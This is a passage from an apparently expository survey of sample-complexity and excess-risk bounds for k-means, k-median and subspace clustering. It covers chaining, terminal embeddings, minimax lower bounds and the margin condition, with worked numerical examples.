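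The paper describes its rate as optimal for the method without random features, but the dependence on k is worse than in known bounds for kernel k-means. The rate exceeds √(k/n) by a factor of k in the limit and k² for the harmonic mean. A bigger problem is that the theorem requires the number of features, D, to be of order (nd/k) · log(n/(kδ)), where d is the dimension of the original data. With a million points in 20 dimensions and ten clusters, that is two million features before the logarithm and the unstated constant. A table of the features would then be larger than the n × n kernel table it was meant to replace.

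In their experiments, Chen and colleagues use far fewer, 4 · log³(2k) rounded up, which is 108 for ten clusters. They derive this rule from a separate theorem on relative error in the limit of infinitely many points, by setting the accuracy ε to one half and keeping only the leading term. At that accuracy, the theorem allows a risk three times the optimum. The omitted terms are also substantial, since the full expression comes to about 1,130 for ten clusters.

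Small numbers of features nevertheless worked in the tests. On six data sets with known labels, agreement between clusters and labels rose quickly up to about 40 features and slowly after that. On a collection of 60,000 images, a related method built on the same features ran on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, while six of the eight methods compared with it ran out of memory. However, agreement with labels is not the same as low risk, and the bound on the excess risk does not apply to so few features.

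## Covering numbers and chaining for k-median and subspace clustering

The bounds for k-means rely on the fact that the term ‖x‖² in the expanded squared distance does not depend on the centres. In k-median the loss is the distance itself,

min over j of ‖x − c_j‖ = √( ‖x‖² + min over j of (‖c_j‖² − 2⟨x, c_j⟩) ),

and the term ‖x‖² is now under the square root. Even for one centre, the signed sum Σ_i σ_i ‖X_i − c‖ no longer reduces to an inner product of c with a random vector, so the Cauchy-Schwarz step has nothing to work on. k-median and k-means are the cases z = 1 and z = 2 of (k,z)-clustering, where the loss is the distance to the nearest centre raised to the power z. Bucarelli and colleagues describe the simple k-means proofs as difficult to extend to other values of z.

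For powers z above 2, the basic contraction inequality is enough. The loss is the k-means loss raised to the power z/2. The k-means loss is at most 4 in the unit ball, and on [0, 4] the power function is Lipschitz with constant (z/2) · 2^(z − 2). The complexity for z = 4 is therefore at most 8 times that of k-means.

For k-median the function to remove is the square root, whose slope is unbounded near zero. One can round it off by using √(t + η²) − η/2 in place of √t. The new function is Lipschitz with constant 1/(2η) and differs from √t by at most η/2. If Rad_n is the k-means complexity, the k-median complexity is at most Rad_n/(2η) + η/2, and the best choice of η gives

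Rad_n (k-median) ≤ √( Rad_n (k-means) ).

The k-means bound of 3k/√n gives a k-median bound of √(3k)/n^(1/4). For ten centres and a million points, the k-median bound is 0.17, compared with 0.03 for k-means. Halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for k-means. A better rate for k-median requires a different method, which counts clusterings instead of manipulating their losses.

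### Nets of loss values

When the sample is fixed and only the signs are random, a clustering affects the signed average only through its list of n losses at the sample points. For t such lists with entries between −1 and 1, the expected value of the largest signed average is at most √(2 log t/n). This is another form of the union bound over finitely many clusterings.

The set of all clusterings is infinite, but many of them have nearly the same losses. An ε-net is a finite set of lists such that the losses of every clustering are within ε of some list in the set at every sample point. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-net. Exchanging a list for one within ε changes its signed average by at most ε, so

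Rad_n ≤ ε + √(2 log N(ε)/n).

(In the unit ball, k-median losses lie between 0 and 2. Subtracting 1 from all of them brings them into the required range without changing the complexity.)

The simplest net comes from a grid of centres. In d dimensions, (1 + 2/ε)^d points are enough to have one within ε of every point of the unit ball. Moving a centre by ε changes its distance to any sample point by at most ε, and so changes the minimum over the k centres by at most ε. Choosing a grid point for each centre gives

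log N(ε) ≤ kd · log(1 + 2/ε).

The logarithm grows slowly enough that we can set ε = 1/n. The complexity is then at most 1/n + √(2kd · log(1 + 2n)/n), which is of order √(kd · log n/n). The same argument works for every fixed z with a finer grid.

For ten centres in a three-dimensional colour space and 10,000 points, this bound is 0.24. For ten clusters of 60,000 images with 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784 and the bound is 1.75, which is uninformative because a signed average of numbers between −1 and 1 cannot exceed 1.

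### Removing the dimension

Randomly projecting the data to fewer dimensions before laying the grid is not enough to fix this. The projection preserves the distances between sample points, as in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, but the net depends on the distances from sample points to centres, and a centre can be anywhere. A matrix that reduces the dimension sends some nonzero vector v to zero, so it maps the centres c and c + v to the same point, even though their distances to the sample may be quite different.

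A terminal embedding avoids this problem. It is a map f from d to m dimensions such that

‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖

for every sample point x and every point y of the whole space. Such a map cannot be linear if m is less than d, for the reason just given. Narayanan and Nelson (2018), in *Optimal terminal dimensionality reduction in Euclidean space*, proved that one exists with m of order (log n)/ε², the same order as in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma.

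Their construction multiplies the sample points by a random matrix and appends an extra coordinate, which is zero for every sample point. The hard part is choosing where to put a new point y. An earlier method, by Elkin and colleagues, places y directly above the image of its nearest sample point, at a height equal to the distance between them. Suppose the sample points are −1, 0 and 2 on a line, the matrix leaves them unchanged, and y = 1. Sample points 0 and 2 are equally near y, and choosing 0 sends y to (0, 1). The distance from y to −1 then falls from 2 to √2, while the distance to 2 rises from 1 to √5, so the ratio of the two distances changes by a factor of √10, about 3.2.

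Mahabadi and colleagues corrected this by shifting the new point sideways so that its inner products with differences between sample points are nearly right. The extra coordinate then restores the exact distance to the nearest sample point. Their proof assumed only that the matrix preserves distances between sample points, and it needed (log n)/ε⁴ dimensions. Narayanan and Nelson kept the construction but also used the fact that random matrices nearly preserve the length of every weighted average of the normalised differences between sample points. This reduced the number of dimensions to (log n)/ε².

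In the log n term of the dimension, n is the number of distinct points. When that number is polynomial in k/ε, *On Optimal Coreset Construction for Euclidean (k,z)-Clustering* (2022) replaces log n with log(k/ε). The theory of sampling error adopted terminal embeddings from such work on coresets, which are small subsets used in place of a large data set.

To build the net, Bucarelli and colleagues apply f to the sample and lay the grid in m dimensions. Since k-median losses are at most 2, the embedding changes them by at most 2ε. Most grid points are not the image of any centre, but this does no harm because a net is only a collection of lists of numbers. Replacing d by m in the size of the grid gives, up to constants,

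log N(ε) ≤ k · log n · log(1/ε)/ε².

The right-hand side no longer depends on the dimension, but we can no longer take ε to be tiny. At ε = 1/√n the right-hand side exceeds kn, so the bound on the complexity exceeds 1. The best ε is about √(log N(ε)/n), which gives a complexity bound of order (k · log² n/n)^(1/4). As a function of n, this is no better than the bound from rounding off the square root.

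### Chaining

Using a single net is wasteful because it treats all the lists as unrelated. Most lists in a fine net are close to many others, and close lists have nearly equal signed averages. Chaining takes advantage of this by using a sequence of nets with accuracies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

For a clustering C, let v_h be a list in the net of accuracy 2^(−h) that approximates its losses. The losses of C can be written as

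v_1 + (v_2 − v_1) + (v_3 − v_2) + … + a remainder.

The union bound is then applied to each difference separately. Both v_h and v_(h+1) are close to the losses of C, so no entry of their difference is larger than 2 · 2^(−h). The number of possible differences is at most the product of the sizes of the two nets, and the logarithm of this product is of order k · 4^h, leaving out logarithmic factors. The expected largest signed average over all these differences is therefore of order

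2^(−h) · √(k · 4^h/n) = √(k/n).

Every scale h contributes the same amount, because finer nets contain many more lists, which multiplies the square root by 2^h, but the differences are smaller by the same factor. After about log₂ n scales the remainder is at most 1/n, so the total is √(k/n) times a power of log n.

The table shows the effect for ten centres and a million points, without constants and logarithms.

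| Accuracy ε | Log-size of the net, k/ε² | Bound from this net alone, ε + √(k/(ε²n)) | Contribution to the chain, ε · √(k/(ε²n)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.51 | 0.0032 |
| 1/4 | 160 | 0.26 | 0.0032 |
| 1/16 | 2,560 | 0.11 | 0.0032 |
| 1/64 | 40,960 | 0.22 | 0.0032 |
| 1/1,024 | 10,485,760 | 3.24 | 0.0032 |

The best single net gives about 0.11. A chain through all ten accuracies from 1/2 to 1/1,024 gives 0.032, plus 0.001 for the remainder.

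With the logarithms restored, Bucarelli and colleagues obtain the following theorem for data in the unit ball and any fixed z. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk R(Ĉ) − R(C_opt) is at most of order

√(k · log⁴ n/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

(The introduction of their paper defines the excess risk this way, but a formula in its preliminaries uses the empirical risk of Ĉ instead of the population risk, which would make the excess risk negative or zero on average.) For k-median, the best earlier bound they cite is of order √(kd/n), which is useless for data with very many coordinates.

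Like the √k bound for k-means, the theorem gives little help in choosing a sample size. For ten centres and a million points, its first term is 0.60 before multiplying by an unstated constant, while the elementary bound √(3k)/n^(1/4) on the k-median complexity is 0.17. Even if the constant in the chained bound is 1, the elementary bound is smaller up to about ten billion points.

### What a net must satisfy

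The sum over scales has a continuous form, known as Dudley's integral. In the version that Foster and Rakhlin use, for losses between −1 and 1 and any β between 0 and 1,

Rad_n ≤ 4β + (12/√n) · ∫ √(log N(ε)) dε, with ε running from β to 1.

If log N(ε) is A/ε², the integral is √A · log(1/β), which grows only logarithmically as β shrinks. If log N(ε) is A/ε⁴, the integral grows like √A/β, and the best choice of β gives a bound of order (A/n)^(1/4). Chaining therefore requires Narayanan and Nelson's improved terminal embedding to beat this fourth-root rate, because the dimension of the older embedding grows as 1/ε⁴.

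For the grid in d dimensions, the integral stays finite down to β = 0, so the factor log n disappears. Klochkov and colleagues obtain the rate √(kd/n) for k-means in this way. For k-median in the unit ball, the constants above give a bound of about 16 · √(kd/n), while a single grid of accuracy 1/√n gives about 3.3 · √(kd/n) for 10,000 points and 3.9 · √(kd/n) for a million. The bound without the logarithm is therefore smaller only for samples larger than anyone could collect.

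Bucarelli and colleagues name two properties of the net that together make chaining work. The logarithm of the net's size must grow no faster than 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The net must also be accurate to within ε at every sample point, not just in total cost. For example, one clustering might have losses 0, 1, 0, 1, … and another 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Their total costs are equal for even n, but their losses differ by 1 at every point, and with random signs their signed sums typically differ by about √n. A net that used one to represent the other would leave a large difference in the chain at every scale.

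A root-mean-square error of at most ε over the sample would also be enough, since the typical size of a signed sum depends on the sum of the squared entries. Klochkov and colleagues use nets of this kind for k-means. Bucarelli and colleagues found no better bounds by relaxing the condition.

### Subspaces as centres

Some data lie near several lines or planes instead of near several points. Lauer mentions separating the moving objects in a video and grouping images of faces as examples from computer vision. In subspace clustering, each centre is a j-dimensional subspace U through the origin, and the loss at x is the distance from x to the nearest of the k subspaces, raised to the power z. When z = 2, this is projective clustering, and when k = 1 too, it is principal component analysis.

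Chaining carries over to subspace clustering unchanged because it involves only lists of losses. The difficulty is finding small enough nets. A subspace is determined by j vectors in d dimensions, so a grid gives log N(ε) of order kjd · log(j/ε) and an error of order √(kjd · log n/n). Removing d again requires some way to reduce the dimension.

Terminal embeddings do not help here because they are not linear. They can map a plane to a complicated curved set, which a grid of planes in the smaller space does not approximate. A random matrix maps subspaces to subspaces, but it preserves distances only for points chosen before the matrix, and the candidate subspaces contain infinitely many other points.

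Projecting the data onto roughly the first kj/ε principal components is a linear operation that nearly preserves the total squared cost of every set of k subspaces, but it may not preserve the loss at each point. Suppose that 9,999 points lie at distance 1 from the origin on one axis of the plane and a single point lies at distance 1 on the other. Projecting onto the first principal component, which is the crowded axis, moves the single point to the origin. Now take the other axis as the subspace. The single point's true loss is 0, but after the projection, adding back the squared length that each point lost makes its loss 1. The total cost rises only from 9,999 to 10,000, an error of about one part in ten thousand.

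Bucarelli and colleagues could not use this reduction in a chaining argument because it is not accurate at each point. A single net based on it has a log-size of order k²j²/ε, which gives a rate of (k²j²/n)^(1/3). Another known reduction, in which about j²/ε sample points span a nearly optimal subspace, also lacks this accuracy and gives a rate of (kj³/n)^(1/3). For ten planes and a million points, these rates are about 0.07 and 0.04, while √(kj²/n) is about 0.006.

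### Many projections instead of one

Bucarelli and colleagues use a different reduction for each subspace because they found no single one that works for all of them. They show that for every subspace U, there is a set M of at most about j/ε² sample points such that, if r is the component of any sample point perpendicular to the span of M, the projection of r onto U has length at most ε‖r‖. This means that r is almost perpendicular to U.

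The proof builds M greedily, starting with no points and adding a sample point that violates the property as long as one exists. Each addition extends the span by a new direction r/‖r‖, which is perpendicular to all the earlier ones and whose projection onto U has squared length greater than ε². For perpendicular unit vectors, these squared lengths add up to at most j, the dimension of U, so the process stops after at most j/ε² additions.

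Write Πx for the projection of x onto the span of M and P_U for the projection onto U. The squared distance from x to U is then approximately

‖Πx‖² − ‖P_U Πx‖² + ‖r‖²,

with an error of at most 2ε‖r‖ + ε²‖r‖². The factor ‖r‖ matters when z = 1. Without it, an error of ε in the squared distance could mean an error of √ε in the distance itself for points close to U. But the square root of the approximation is at least ‖r‖, and dividing by it leaves an error of order ε in the distance.

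Once M is known, ‖Πx‖ and ‖r‖ are known exactly for every sample point, and only ‖P_U Πx‖ requires a grid. This term depends on j vectors in the span of M, which has at most j/ε² dimensions, so specifying them takes about j²/ε² numbers. The proof Bucarelli and colleagues give for the grid's size is a copy of the greedy argument, but the claim is easy to check, since moving each of the j vectors by at most ε/√j changes ‖P_U Πx‖ by at most ε.

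It remains to count the sets M. There are at most about n^(j/ε²) of them, so including all of them in the net adds only (j/ε²) · log n to its log-size. For k subspaces, up to a further factor of log(1/ε),

log N(ε) is of order (k/ε²) · ( j · log n + j² · log(j/ε) ).

Both conditions for chaining now hold, because the logarithm of the cover's size grows as 1/ε² and the approximation is accurate at every sample point. Chaining then gives an excess risk bound of order √(kj²/n), up to logarithms, for every fixed z and in any dimension. According to Bucarelli and colleagues, these were the first proven bounds for most of these problems.

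For planes, a set M can have 200 points at an accuracy of 0.1 and 800 at an accuracy of 0.05. A 28 × 28 image has only 784 coordinates, so for such data the projections reduce the dimension only at the coarse scales of the chain.

### A sharper bound for squared distances

The inner-product argument does work for projective clustering, and it gives a better dependence on j. The squared distance from x to U is ‖x‖² − ‖P_U x‖², and ‖P_U x‖² is the entrywise inner product of the matrices P_U and xxᵀ. As vectors of d² numbers, xxᵀ has length ‖x‖² ≤ 1 and P_U has length √j. The random-walk calculation for a single k-means centre then gives a complexity of at most √(j/n) for one subspace.

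Lauer extended this to k subspaces by adding up their complexities, which gives k · √(j/n). Bucarelli and colleagues used Foster and Rakhlin's maximum-norm contraction inequality to reduce the factor k to √k, which gives an excess risk of order √(kj/n), up to logarithms.

That rate was already known. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, had proved that the uniform deviation over all sets of k subspaces is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the sample size reaches a constant times

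(kj/ε²) · log⁴(kj/ε) + (j/ε²) · log(1/δ).

Their subspaces do not have to pass through the origin, and the bound, like the other dimension-free bounds, does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. Bucarelli and colleagues prove a lower bound for projective clustering that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

Fefferman and colleagues proved the bound while working out how large a sample is needed to test whether a distribution lies close to a smooth curved surface of low dimension. They covered each candidate surface with small balls and treated the balls' centres as k-means centres, which turned a uniform bound for k-means into one for surfaces. The number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface, whereas the bound for flat subspaces is linear in j.

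The sharper rate √(kj/n) holds for every fixed z ≥ 2, although Bucarelli and colleagues write that its proof cannot be extended to general z. For points in the unit ball, squared distances to a subspace through the origin lie in [0, 1], where the function t^(z/2) is Lipschitz with constant z/2. By the contraction inequality, the complexity for the power z is therefore at most z/2 times that of projective clustering. Plain distances (z = 1) still need the construction with many projections, which leaves an extra factor of √j. This factor is at most √2 for lines and planes.

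### Pseudo-dimension, the older route

Before these constructions, the usual way to bound a covering number was to count patterns. Given m points and a threshold for each, a clustering's pattern is the set of points whose loss is above their threshold. The pseudo-dimension of the class is the largest m for which some choice of points and thresholds makes all 2^m patterns occur. A class with pseudo-dimension D has nets with a log-size of order D · log(1/ε), and chaining then gives an error of order √(D/n).

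For clustering with k centres in d dimensions, the count is short. The loss at x exceeds a threshold if x lies outside k balls, one around each centre. If one adds ‖x‖² minus the squared threshold distance as a further coordinate, each of these conditions says that a point in d + 1 dimensions lies on a given side of a flat boundary. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, such boundaries separate m points in at most m^(d+2) ways, so k of them produce at most m^(k(d+2)) patterns. All 2^m patterns can occur only if

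m ≤ k(d + 2) · log₂ m.

For ten centres in three dimensions, m is at most 438. In general, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order kd · log(kd), which gives a bound of order √(kd/n), up to logarithmic factors. This argument covers every power z, because raising losses and thresholds to the same power does not change which losses exceed their thresholds. Klochkov and colleagues cite 2017 work by Bachem and colleagues that used pseudo-dimension to analyse k-means in d dimensions.

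In a space of infinitely many dimensions, the pseudo-dimension is infinite even for a single centre. Take m perpendicular unit vectors e_1, …, e_m, and let the centre be the sum of the vectors ±e_i/√m, with any choice of signs. The squared distance from the centre to e_i is 2 − 2/√m if the i-th sign is plus and 2 + 2/√m if it is minus. With all thresholds at 2, the signs can therefore produce every pattern of losses above and below the thresholds, however large m is. But each loss differs from its threshold by only 2/√m, which for large m is too little to affect the average loss much.

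The fat-shattering dimension takes this into account by counting only patterns in which every loss differs from its threshold by more than a margin γ. In the example, m must then be less than 4/γ². Fefferman and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for k centres. They consider s points on which all patterns occur with margin γ, and project the points and centres at random to about (log(s + k))/γ² dimensions. The projection changes the relevant inner products by less than the margin, so on average at least half of all patterns still occur. The Sauer-Shelah lemma limits the number of patterns possible in so few dimensions, and solving for s gives a fat-shattering dimension of order k/γ², up to logarithms.

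This is the same 1/ε² growth that terminal embeddings produce, and a version of Dudley's integral turns it into the rate √(k/n) for k-means. Earlier work used the same random projection, and Fefferman and colleagues note that its bounds were weaker because it didn't use chaining. For subspaces, Fefferman and colleagues write the squared distance as √(3(j + 5)) times an inner product of vectors of length at most 1. The required accuracy is then finer by a factor of order √j, which multiplies the sample size by j and gives the rate √(kj/n).

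## How fast the excess risk can fall

The upper bounds for k-means, k-median and subspace clustering all shrink as 1/√n. No cleverer proof can change this as long as the guarantee has to cover every bounded distribution. Bartlett and colleagues showed that, whatever method an analyst uses to compute k centres from n points, there is a distribution on the unit ball of d-dimensional space for which the expected excess risk is at least a constant times

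√(k^(1 − 4/d)/n).

The bound holds for three or more centres, provided that n is not too small compared with k.

### Clusterings that a sample cannot rank

The construction uses m = 2k/3 pairs of points. The points in a pair are Δ apart, and different pairs lie further from each other. Half of the pairs are heavy, with mass (1 + δ)/m each, and half are light, with mass (1 − δ)/m each. Each pair's mass is divided equally between its two points. With k = 3m/2 centres, half of the pairs can have a centre on each point, which reduces their cost to zero. Each remaining pair shares one centre at its midpoint, which costs Δ²/4 times the pair's mass. The best clustering therefore gives two centres to every heavy pair. Giving two centres to a light pair instead of a heavy one raises the risk by (2δ/m) · Δ²/4.

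Each pair receives about n/m sample points, with fluctuations of order √(n/m). The expected counts of a heavy and a light pair differ by 2δn/m, so the counts do not reliably show which pair is heavier if δ is about √(m/n). A fixed fraction of the choices is then wrong, and the excess risk is of order δΔ², which is Δ² · √(k/n). Since m separate pairs fit into the unit ball only if Δ is at most of order m^(−1/d), the factor Δ² contributes k^(−2/d), which gives the bound above.

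For d below 4, the lower bound falls as k grows, because the optimal risk falls too. In the construction, about half of the mass has a loss of Δ²/4, so the optimal risk is about Δ²/8. Relative to that risk, the excess is of order √(k/n) in every dimension. In absolute terms, the upper bound √(k/n) is k^(2/d) times the lower bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten clusters of images with 784 pixels, this factor is 1.006, so Liu and colleagues treat √(k/n) as the right rate in high dimensions. For a thousand colours in three dimensions, the factor is 100.

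The smallest case has three centres and two pairs of points. The numbers 0 and 1 each have mass (1 + δ)/4, and 10 and 11 each have mass (1 − δ)/4. The best centres are 0, 1 and 10.5, with a risk of (1 − δ)/8. The centres 0.5, 10 and 11 have a risk of (1 + δ)/8, which is an excess of δ/4. Except in near-ties, the empirical risk minimizer gives two centres to whichever pair has more sample points. The left pair receives nδ more points than the right on average, with a standard deviation of about √n. For δ = 1/√n, the right pair has more points in 16 per cent of samples, and the expected excess risk from this error alone is 0.04/√n. An analyst who knew everything except which pair was heavier could do no better, because only the sample counts give evidence of that.

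The same difficulty arises with two centres, and the 1/√n lower bound fails only for a single centre. If three points at −1, 0 and 1 have nearly equal masses, the middle point should share a centre with its lighter neighbour, but a small sample is not enough to tell which neighbour that is. Antos (2005), in *Improved Minimax Bounds on the Test and Training Distortion of Empirically Designed Vector Quantizers*, gave a simpler proof of the lower bound with much better constants and showed that two centres already behave like the general case.

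### The lower bound for subspaces

For projective clustering, Bucarelli and colleagues use single points instead of pairs. Their distribution is supported on 2kj coordinate vectors, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Half of them are heavy, with mass p each, and the other half are light, with mass p(1 − ε) each, where p = 1/(kj(2 − ε)) makes the masses add up to one. A coordinate vector costs 0 if one of the k subspaces contains it and 1 if it is perpendicular to all of them. A subspace of dimension j can contain at most j of these vectors. Partly covering more of them doesn't help, because the squared lengths of the vectors' projections onto the subspace add up to at most j. The best k subspaces therefore contain the kj heavy vectors, which leaves a risk of kj · p(1 − ε). Replacing a heavy vector with a light one adds pε to the risk.

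The sample contains about n/(2kj) copies of each vector, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that number. The expected counts of heavy and light vectors differ by about nε/(2kj), which is large compared with the standard deviation only when n is well above kj/ε². For smaller samples, a fixed fraction of the kj choices is wrong, and the excess risk is a fixed fraction of kj · pε ≈ ε/2. Setting ε = √(kj/n) gives an excess risk of order √(kj/n).

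For ten planes and 10,000 points, kj is 20 and ε is 0.045. A heavy vector appears about 256 times in the sample and a light one about 244 times, with a standard deviation of about 15. The empirical risk minimizer includes roughly 7 light vectors among its 20. Its excess risk is about 0.008, compared with an optimal risk of 0.49, so the constant in front of √(kj/n) is about 0.2 in this example.

### The same distribution with more data

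These lower bounds use a different distribution for each n. The gaps δ and ε shrink as the sample grows, so the choice becomes harder as fast as the evidence improves. In practice the distribution is fixed, and the excess risk may then fall much faster.

The table uses the three-centre example with δ fixed at 0.01. The excess risk now has two sources. The sample may lead to the wrong pair sharing a centre, which adds δ/4 = 0.0025. The shared centre also sits at the mean of its sample points instead of the midpoint of its pair, which adds about 0.25/n.

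| Sample size n | Chance of splitting the wrong pair | Expected excess from that error (millionths) | Expected excess from the misplaced centre (millionths) | Total (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 1,150 | 2,500 | 3,650 |
| 1,000 | 38% | 940 | 250 | 1,190 |
| 10,000 | 16% | 397 | 25 | 422 |
| 100,000 | 0.08% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Between 100 and 10,000 points, the total excess risk falls roughly as n^(−0.47), close to the worst-case rate. Somewhere above 10,000 points, the sample becomes large enough to identify the heavier pair. After that, the excess risk comes only from the misplaced centre and falls as 1/n.

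For any distribution on finitely many points, the expected excess risk of the empirical risk minimizer is at most C/n, where the constant C depends on the distribution. Antos, Györfi and György proved this in 2005, as Levrard (2012) reports in *Fast rates for empirical vector quantization*.

Treating each centre as a sample mean gives a rough value for C. Suppose the clusters are well separated and the sample is large enough to identify them. If cluster j has mass p_j and its points have mean squared distance σ_j² from its centre, about np_j sample points determine that centre. The centre's expected squared error is then about σ_j²/(np_j), and it affects a share p_j of the population. The total excess risk is therefore about Σ_j σ_j²/n. If all clusters have the same spread, this is k/n times the optimal risk. With ten clusters and 10,000 points, the excess would be about 0.1 per cent of the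 optimal risk.

### A single centre

The uniform deviation Δ_n, the largest gap between empirical and population risk over all candidates, cannot reveal such fast rates. One centre is enough to show why. Let μ be the population mean, X̄ the sample mean and σ² the expected squared distance of a point from μ. Then

R(c) = σ² + ‖c − μ‖².

The empirical risk minimizer is X̄, and its excess risk ‖X̄ − μ‖² has mean σ²/n, in line with Linder's formula.

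For the uniform deviation, subtract the population risk from the empirical risk:

R_n(c) − R(c) = [ (1/n) · Σ_i ‖X_i‖² − E‖X‖² ] − 2⟨c, X̄ − μ⟩.

The centre c can be any point of the unit ball, so it can point along X̄ − μ or against it. The largest absolute value is

Δ_n = | (1/n) · Σ_i ‖X_i‖² − E‖X‖² | + 2‖X̄ − μ‖.

With σ² = 1/4 and 10,000 points, the expected excess risk is 0.000025. The typical length of X̄ − μ is 0.005, so the second term of the uniform deviation is about 0.01, or 400 times the expected excess risk. This term is so much larger because it is proportional to the length of X̄ − μ, which is small, while the excess risk is the square of that length.

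Both terms of Δ_n overestimate how much sampling error adds to the excess risk. The first shifts the empirical risk of every centre equally, and the second reaches its full size only for centres on the edge of the ball.

### Measuring deviations near the optimum

Localization removes both sources of waste by comparing each candidate directly with the optimum and measuring the random error only among candidates close to it. With one centre, the empirical difference R_n(c) − R_n(μ) differs from the true difference R(c) − R(μ) by −2⟨c − μ, X̄ − μ⟩, because the common shift cancels. This error is at most 2‖c − μ‖ · ‖X̄ − μ‖ in absolute value, which shrinks as c approaches μ.

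The empirical risk minimizer has an empirical risk no higher than that of μ, so its excess risk cannot exceed the random error:

‖c − μ‖² ≤ 2‖c − μ‖ · ‖X̄ − μ‖.

Dividing by ‖c − μ‖ and squaring shows that the excess risk is at most 4‖X̄ − μ‖², which has mean 4σ²/n, or 0.0001 in the example. The bound is only four times the true value, even though the argument doesn't use the formula for the minimizer.

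With k centres, let h be the distance from C to the nearest optimal set, defined as the square root of the summed squared distances between matching centres. If the data and the centres lie in a ball of radius M, replacing the optimal set by C changes the loss at any point by at most 4Mh. The random error in the comparison is then at most of order h/√n, say Kh/√n. The other ingredient is curvature: the excess risk must be at least a · h² for some positive constant a. Since the empirical risk minimizer's excess risk is at most the random error,

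a · h² ≤ Kh/√n.

Hence h is at most K/(a√n), and the excess risk is at most K²/(an). The minimizer can be far from the optimum when the risk surface is flat (small a) or when the sample can shift the minimizer in many directions (large K).

The bound on the random error must hold for all candidates at once. Levrard's proof sorts them into shells of increasing distance from the optimum and controls the supremum in each shell by its expected value. Talagrand's concentration inequality, which accounts for the variance of the functions, then gives a bound that holds with high probability.

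Antos, Györfi and György expressed the curvature requirement through the variance. For some positive v, every C must have an optimal set C_opt such that

R(C) − R(C_opt) ≥ v · Var( ℓ_C(X) − ℓ_(C_opt)(X) ),

where ℓ_C(X) is the loss of C at X. In words, a clustering whose losses differ noticeably from those of the optimum must also have a noticeably higher risk. The three-centre example shows what goes wrong otherwise. The losses of the two candidate clusterings differ by 0.25 at every point, in one direction on the left pair and in the other on the right. The variance of the difference is about 1/16, but the excess risk is only δ/4, so v can be no larger than about 4δ. As δ falls to zero, the guarantee becomes worthless. For bounded data and a fixed v, their theorem bounds the expected excess risk by a constant times (log n)/n.

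### When the risk surface is curved

Pollard had found that curvature near the optimum is guaranteed if the distribution has a continuous density and the matrix of second derivatives of the risk is positive definite at every optimal set of centres. Chou derived from Pollard's work that the excess risk is then of order 1/n in probability, but this result is asymptotic and gives no bound for a particular n. Antos, Györfi and György turned it into a bound on the expected excess risk for every n, with an extra factor of log n, and Levrard removed that factor for bounded data. Under the weaker assumption that the optimal centres are unique, the expected excess risk for bounded data falls faster than 1/√n, according to Liu and colleagues, but their result does not specify the rate.

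Whether Pollard's matrix is positive definite depends on the density at the boundaries between clusters. If the clusters stayed fixed, moving a centre away from the mean of its cluster would always raise the risk. But when a centre moves, the boundary moves with it, and some points near the boundary switch to the closer centre. Switching lowers their contribution to the risk and so flattens the risk surface. This effect grows with the density at the boundary.

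The simplest favourable case is a distribution on k equal balls with equal mass. Levrard shows that the balls' centres are the optimal cluster centres if the balls are far enough apart. In the plane, the condition is that neighbouring centres are at least eight radii apart. No mass then lies near a boundary between clusters, so no point changes cluster when the centres move slightly.

Clear gaps are not necessary for a fast rate, so a fast rate is no evidence that the data contain separate clusters. For example, the density 1 − |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 has a single peak at 0. With k = 2, the best centres are −1/3 and 1/3, and the boundary between them runs through the peak. The matrix of second derivatives has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1/3 and 1. Both are positive, and the excess risk falls as 1/n. For large n its expected value is about 0.22/n, or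 0.000022 for 10,000 points, compared with an optimal risk of 0.056.

### The margin condition

Pollard's condition is hard to check, and the resulting constant is unknown. Levrard (2015), in *Nonasymptotic bounds for vector quantization in Hilbert spaces*, replaced it with a condition on the mass near the boundaries, which works in any dimension and does not need a density. Suppose that the data lie in a ball of radius M. Let B be the smallest distance between two centres of the same optimal set, and let p_min be the mass of the lightest cluster in any optimal clustering. Let p(t) be the probability that a point lies within t of a boundary between optimal clusters, taking the largest value if several sets are optimal. The margin condition with radius r_0 is

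p(t) ≤ ( B · p_min/(128M²) ) · t for all t up to r_0.

The constant 128 comes from balancing the two effects of moving the centres. If they move by h in total, the risk with the old groups rises by at least p_min · h². Only points within 4√2 · Mh/B of a boundary can switch groups, and each of them lowers its cost by at most 8√2 · Mh. Under the margin condition, the total saving is at most

8√2 · Mh · ( B · p_min/(128M²) ) · 4√2 · Mh/B = p_min · h²/2.

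At least half of the increase remains, so near an optimal set the excess risk is at least (p_min/2) · h², which is the curvature that localization requires.

The margin condition is severe, since B is at most 2M and p_min at most 1/k, so the mass within distance t of a boundary can be at most t/(64kM). With ten clusters, no more than 16 points in 100,000 may lie within M/10 of a boundary, if r_0 is at least that large. The single-peaked density above has about 768 times too much mass near its boundary, although its excess risk falls as 1/n. MacQueen's uniform disc with two centres also fails the condition, which implies that only finitely many sets of centres are optimal, because every diameter of the disc contains an optimal pair.

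Levrard also applied the condition to k Gaussian clusters in the plane, cut off outside a large ball. For two clusters of equal weight and spread, the means must be about 68 standard deviations apart to meet the sufficient condition. Even at ten standard deviations, fewer than one point in a million falls on the wrong side of the boundary. The result also assumes that k equals the number of Gaussian components, because nobody has a general description of where the optimal centres lie when the two numbers differ.

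A further quantity enters the rate. A local minimum is a set of centres that no small movement can improve. The separation ε is the smallest excess risk of any local minimum that is not optimal, and Levrard proves that it is positive under the margin condition. With probability at least 1 − e^(−x), the excess risk of the empirical risk minimizer is then at most

C_0 · κ · (k + log s) · M²/n + (9κ + 4) · 16M² · x/n,

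where C_0 is an unspecified constant, s is the number of different optimal sets, and

κ = 4kM² · max( 1/ε, 64M²/(p_min · B² · r_0²) ).

The theorem's bound does not depend on the dimension, so the theorem also covers kernel k-means. Earlier proofs of the 1/n rate used covering numbers in d dimensions, and their constants grew with d.

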